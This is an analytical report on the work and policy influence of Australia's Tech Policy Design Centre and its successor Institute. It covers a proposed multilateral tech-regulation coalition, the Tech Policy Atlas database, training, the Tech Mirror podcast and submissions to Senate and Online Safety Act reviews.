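Weaver and Hawkins had already suggested another source of bargaining power in their essay "System Update: An Australian-led new deal for tech", published in the *Tech Wars* issue of the journal *Australian Foreign Affairs* (Pearlman, 2025). They proposed an Interoperable Tech Regulation Initiative, a group of countries that would support one another in regulating technology. "Interoperable" rules work together across borders without having to be identical.

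Weaver explained the reasoning to Riley in *Building a multilateral coalition for global tech regulation*. She saw three simultaneous upheavals: rapid advances in AI, a shift in global power driven largely by President Trump, and more serious wars than at any time since 1945. The United States was leaving a vacuum in international affairs. American companies dominated the technologies that Australia wanted to regulate, and Washington had become a less reliable partner.

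Under her plan, Australia would bring together countries that want to regulate technology within their own borders. The members would combine their market power and political influence. If another government used economic pressure against one member, the others would, "in principle", stand with it.

Suppose Australia makes social media companies pay for harm to children, and the US government threatens a tariff on Australian beef. Australia might give way if it is alone. If ten other countries have similar laws and promise a joint response, the US government has to consider a dispute with all eleven. The companies also find it harder to threaten to leave, because they would lose eleven markets.

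Weaver thinks Australia is well placed to lead. She pointed to its online safety rules, inquiries into digital platforms, long involvement in UN negotiations and appointment of the first cyber ambassador. She admitted that Australian tech regulation has many problems, but said most countries have done less. This record gives Australia credibility, though it doesn't show that other countries would make sacrifices on its behalf.

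That is the hardest part of the plan. In the example, a partner that exports no beef would have to risk its own trade to defend Australia's. Washington could also offer that partner a better deal for staying out. The words "in principle" let members back away, but a more binding promise would attract fewer members.

Market power also works better against some companies than others. A social media company loses users and advertising when it leaves a country, but a developer with a scarce frontier model may have more customers than it can serve, and its government may be the one restricting sales. A coalition that relies on American AI would therefore be vulnerable to the US government limiting its access, which a joint response on tariffs could not easily counter.

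Other researchers support the general idea of acting together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that a group of them can keep meaningful agency. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* (November 2026) says smaller democracies are steadily building the leverage to set their own terms. How much they can gain depends on how the technology develops, so *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios for these countries instead of one forecast.

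### Regulation and risk

Weaver and Hawkins favour regulating large technology companies but do not think every problem needs a new law. Hawkins made both points shortly after the launch, saying that there were many ways to regulate these companies and that it was wrong to see such policies as "anti-tech" (Panichi 2025, *New Australian tech-policy think-tank won't be 'anti-tech,' key official says*). Their view fits the Centre's earlier preference for strengthening existing regulators, although the Institute identified regulatory oversight as a gap in its assessment.

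When Weaver argued for the coalition, she stressed political dangers: economic coercion, the dominance of a few American companies, and a world that is getting worse for democracies. Her central question was how governments could "reassert national sovereignty to regulate technology within our borders". Model safety has a smaller place in the Institute's work. The draft Tool included model safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and rated Australia's capability as emerging. It is one of about a hundred capabilities and counts for no more in the totals than any other. People who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe would object to that weighting, since a country could score well on almost all the other capabilities and still be unable to tell whether a model was safe to use.

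### The Prime Minister's speech of July 2026

A month after the assessment appeared, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out the Government's AI plans at Sydney University. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) describes a government that believes it can gain the benefits of AI while coping with the harms. ASPI's *Whose rules for AI?* (2026) contrasts Albanese's answer on who should set the rules with the one Chinese President Xi Jinping gave the same week.

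If a prime minister talks about Australia's "agency" over AI, that would not by itself show the Institute's influence, because the word was in circulation before the Institute adopted it. Anthony (2025) made the case for AI agency in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* in May 2025, six months before the Institute's draft. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also suggests that "AI agency" describes what most countries want better than "AI sovereignty" does. A speechwriter could have taken the term from any of these sources, or just used an ordinary English word.

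Policy changes would be better evidence of the Institute's influence than shared vocabulary. The Government announced an Office of AI that month to coordinate Australia's response to AI, according to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026). The Institute had just asked for better coordination, and the Centre had proposed a coordination office in 2023. But the Centre's office would have covered all tech policy, and the announcement came only a few weeks after the Institute's assessment, which is rarely enough time for a government to design a new agency. A commitment to trade critical minerals for chips, or to fund medical data as an AI strength, would be much easier to trace to the Institute because those proposals are more specific.

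## The policy database, courses, events and evidence to Parliament

To reach officials and politicians, the Centre and the Institute have used reports, a database of tech laws, a guide for officials, training, a podcast and submissions to inquiries. A minister's speech at a launch is evidence of access to the minister, and a committee's quotation from a submission is evidence that someone read it, but neither is evidence that a law or a budget changed as a result.

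### The Tech Policy Atlas

The Tech Policy Atlas is a free public database of national tech laws, regulations, strategies and policies. Its subjects range from cyber security and AI to media literacy and telecommunications, according to Brookes in *Researchers plot world’s tech regulations*. The Atlas was meant to save people from having to work out which government website to go to. Weaver described this as one of the hardest parts of researching tech policy in the launch statement, published in Eco Voice as *Tech Policy Design Centre Launches Mission to Map the World’s Technology Policy*.

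The Centre built it partly from outside contributions:

1. Anyone could send in a document through an online form, and people with many documents could contact the team directly.
2. The Centre's researchers checked what came in. They did so daily, according to the Australian National University's *World-leading atlas puts global tech policy on the map* (2023).
3. They sorted entries by country, jurisdiction, category (the subject) and type (the kind of document).
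4. They added the publication date, a link to the original source and an archived copy.

The archived copy is useful because governments often move web pages or replace old texts. A user could filter the database to find consumer protection rules for online shopping in India, ethical frameworks for AI in Colombia, or Tonga's legislation on digital abuse. An Australian official drafting a law on online abuse could read how Tonga defined the offence.

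The official would still not know whether Tonga enforces its law, because the Atlas collects the texts of laws and policies, not their results. Gaps are also hard to interpret because the Atlas relies on contributors. If it has no AI strategy for a country, the country may not have one, or may have one that nobody sent in.

The Atlas grew quickly:

| Stage | Jurisdictions | Records |
|---|---|---|
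| Launch announcement | 36 | Over 2,000 |
| Before the November 2023 expansion | 36 | 3,000 |
| After the expansion | 72 | Over 5,000 |

The expansion, announced on 7 November 2023, added every country in the Indo-Pacific and improved search and sorting. The launch date is less clear. The university gave 2022 as the year of release, but Bushell-Embling (2023) reported the 36-country launch as news on 29 September 2023 in *ANU researchers publish Tech Policy Atlas*. The Centre probably put a first version online in 2022 and publicised it more widely in September 2023. If so, either the Atlas gained about 1,000 records in under six weeks, or the launch statement used an old count. The trade press may also have picked up the statement late.

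The interactive version of the *Global Tech Policy Atlas* was on the Centre's own website, and the ANU Library helps maintain a permanent collection. The library's page for the Atlas shows 2,126 records, which is close to the launch figure but less than half of the later total, so the library seems to hold only part of the Atlas.

It is unclear whether anyone has updated either version since the Centre closed. The daily checks depended on the Centre's staff, and a database of laws soon goes out of date without them. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, for example, passed Parliament in late November 2024, around the time the university withdrew its funding. The Atlas is still a good record of the law up to about 2023, but users need to check later changes elsewhere.

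There is little evidence of who has used the Tech Policy Atlas. The British research centre REPHRAIN recommends it on a page titled *Tech Policy Atlas*, using the university's own description of it as a "one-stop-shop". This shows that the Atlas had a reputation abroad, but not that it helped any official write a better law.

### The Design Kit and the courses

The Centre and its partners wanted the Tech Policy Design Kit, their online guide for officials and companies, to set a baseline for good policy design. Giggacher wrote in the university's announcement that they planned modules for government, industry and civil society. The Centre delivered a trial version, presenting the first three modules in mid-2022 at a workshop for senior public servants, technology executives, academics and industry associations.

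Weaver promised Riley that all the modules would be public from the end of that July. Two more were in preparation, one on which federal department or agency handled which tech issue and the other on how Australian technology companies raise money. Weaver thought officials who understood the investment cycle would make better policy. The kit was also meant for small local firms that can't afford a government relations team and don't know whom to call.

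The finished kit was probably not used much. In February 2024, ANU's list of highlights from the Centre's pilot included the Atlas, the two coordination reports, the podcast and a parliamentary group, but not the kit. The university would probably have mentioned the kit if departments had adopted it. The change of government may also have reduced its use. The head of the taskforce that worked on the kit in the Prime Minister's department had presented it as support for the Digital Economy Strategy, which predated the May 2022 election. Weaver saw the new government as an opportunity for a "reset" between officials and industry, but that government also had little reason to promote its predecessor's strategy.

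The university also planned for the Centre to develop Australia's first dedicated tech policy curriculum and create a career path into the field, according to Canberra Daily's *ANU makes tech policy research centre permanent*. A few months later the Centre was still designing the programme. In a note to listeners of its *Tech Mirror* podcast, it asked for ideas on how to train people already working in tech policy and bring in new ones. The university cut the Centre's funding later that year, which left little time to start a course.

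The Institute has had more success selling training. Its contract to train diplomats is the best evidence that this teaching has reached officials, though the contract record doesn't show how many people took part or whether they negotiated differently afterwards.

### The podcast and the under-16 social media law

Weaver hosts *Tech Mirror*, which continued after the move from the university. In March 2022, the Tech Policy Design Centre released a special episode on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Her guests were Michele Markoff, a senior cyber official at the US State Department, and Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who headed a digital policy institute in Berlin. They discussed how international law applies to cyber operations, the subject of Weaver's UN work.

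The Institute's most ambitious podcast project was *Australia vs Social Media*, a five-part series in November 2025. It covered the law, in effect from 10 December, that requires social media companies to keep under-16s from having accounts. According to the episode notes (Tech Policy Design Institute, 2026), episodes covered the politics behind the law, its legal limits, how it would work in practice and what should come next. The practical episode answered questions from young people and parents and linked to helplines and guides to parental controls.

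Weaver had good access to the most important regulators. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, and Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, appeared in each of the last four parts. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the competition regulator, joined them in the final one. But Inman Grant enforces the law and also advises the Institute, so listeners had reason to want outside voices as well.

The series' guests included Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, and Amanda Third, a researcher on young people and technology. Kind had published an article in November 2024 titled "Laws not bans can make kids safer online". The second part of the series described how the law passed despite experts' reservations.

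Parliament had passed the law a year before the series, so the podcast could help people understand it but not affect the vote. In the final part, Weaver discussed reforms still to come: privacy law, a ban on unfair trading practices, competition codes, and a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Government had announced the duty of care in November 2024, before the series proposed it as a priority.

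The 2026 season has dealt more with AI and geopolitics. Weaver interviewed analysts of American and Chinese technology policy, and the notes to several episodes linked to the Institute's draft on AI agency. Her five guests for an episode on the AI summit in Delhi included O'Shea, the Institute's head of strategy Meredith Hodgman, and David Masters of Atlassian, who is also a director of the Institute. In 2024, ANU called *Tech Mirror* Australia's leading tech policy podcast but gave no audience figures.

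### Evidence to the Senate inquiry on AI

The Centre's best-documented contribution to Parliament was submission 68 to a Senate inquiry on adopting AI. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists the 245 numbered submissions the inquiry accepted, including ones from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

At a hearing on 20 May 2024, Senator Fatima Payman asked the Centre about a New York law on independent audits of AI systems, and the Centre sent a written answer the next month. The final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), followed in November. Its chapter on regulation, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, cites the Centre's submission six times.

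All six citations concern other countries. The Centre argued that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were essential points of reference, but that Australia should also know how a wider range of countries govern AI. The Atlas was based on the same idea. Weaver had said at its launch that the progress of developing countries amazed her most.

The committee relied on the Centre for much of its account of China and South Korea. China had introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-generated media, generative AI and facial recognition since 2021, and was considering a single national AI law. South Korea tied its AI rules closely to data protection law and had separate rules for areas such as driverless vehicles, healthcare and finance.

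The senators used this material as background. They made three recommendations on regulation:

- a new law covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy
- a definition of "high-risk" based on principles, with a list of examples
- the inclusion of general-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list

They did not credit the Centre for any of them. One reason they gave for a new law was consistency with the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Centre had warned against relying only on a nearly identical group of countries, so its main point seems to have had little effect on the conclusion. The chapter also discusses audits of AI systems without citing the Centre's answer on New York.

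The first recommendation is in some tension with the Centre's earlier work but doesn't contradict it. The Centre wanted existing regulators to keep their roles, and those regulators could enforce a new AI law. The senators were rejecting a different idea, that Australia could manage by adapting its existing laws, because they feared this would leave gaps and produce inconsistent rules.

The Government did not adopt the senators' main recommendation either. A year after their report, it kept to existing laws in its National AI Plan. The report cited the Centre's submission, but the submission did not lead to a change in policy.

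During the inquiry, the Government also had more direct advice from a temporary AI Expert Group, which the industry minister had announced in February 2024 to advise on testing, transparency and accountability for high-risk AI. The group was to consider how to define "high-risk" and which safeguards to make compulsory, and to finish by the end of June. Weaver was not one of its 12 members, who had a say in the design of the safeguards before the Government published its proposals that September.

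Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. The Institute's assessment of Australia's AI capabilities, published two months earlier, would be obvious evidence for the committee, but it is unclear whether the Institute has taken part.

### The review of the Online Safety Act

The Tech Policy Design Centre also sent a ten-page submission, number 148, to the independent review of the Online Safety Act. Delia Rickard, a former regulator, led the review and delivered her report in October 2024. It is hard to tell whether the submission influenced the result because so many people contributed. The Australian Government's *Report Online Safety Act review released* counted 72 meetings and more than 2,200 responses to the public consultation.

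In *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, Rickard (2024) thought that removing harmful posts one at a time was inadequate for the scale of the problem. She recommended a duty of care like the one employers have for workplace safety. The largest and riskiest services would have to assess their risks at least once a year, reduce them and report on how well they had done. The maximum fine would rise from $782,500 to $50 million or 5 per cent of global turnover, whichever was greater.

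Rickard pointed out that the United Kingdom and the European Union had already moved to this kind of regulation, so even if the Centre had asked for exactly the same thing, she would have had well-known foreign models to draw on. Her report also discusses the case for a future Digital Services Commission. If that meant merging several regulators, it would go against the Centre's advice to coordinate them.

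After this review, the Government committed to the duty of care in November 2024 and confirmed it in its formal response in April 2026. It said it would implement or further consider 64 of the 67 recommendations, though "further consider" promises very little. Digital Rights Watch's *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) argued that the duty's success would depend on how it worked in practice, and that a badly designed one could lead to censorship. The Centre was only one of more than 2,000 participants in the process that led to reform.

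### Parliamentarians and ministers

ANU counted the launch of the Parliamentary Friends of Tech Policy among the Centre's achievements. Parliamentary friendship groups are informal and let members of different parties meet outside experts. They can't amend a bill or require a minister to answer questions. ANU named no members and mentioned no meetings in its announcement, so the group is evidence of little more than interest among parliamentarians.

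Organisations other than the Centre and the Institute also brief politicians on AI. The ANU School of Cybernetics, a separate part of the university, ran the "Decoding AI" sessions, and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, held a roundtable at Parliament House in May 2026.

The Institute's clearest access to a minister came at the launch of its fund in Sydney, where Ayres spoke as industry minister. Paul Fletcher, a former communications minister from the opposing party, also attended. Ayres said policymakers needed "evidence-based, thoughtful material" that they could argue with and use. He was excited about the think tank's "capacity to shape the debate", but he announced no policy based on its work.

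Ayres did have firm views on AI. He wanted Australia to adopt it early, train workers, invest in digital infrastructure and support local technology companies. He also said that the national interests behind the Government's critical minerals policy applied equally to AI. The Institute later proposed trading those minerals for AI chips. Ayres referred in his speech to the Treasurer's productivity roundtable, which dates it to around August 2025, before the Institute published its first draft on AI agency. The minister may have influenced the Institute on AI as much as it influenced him.
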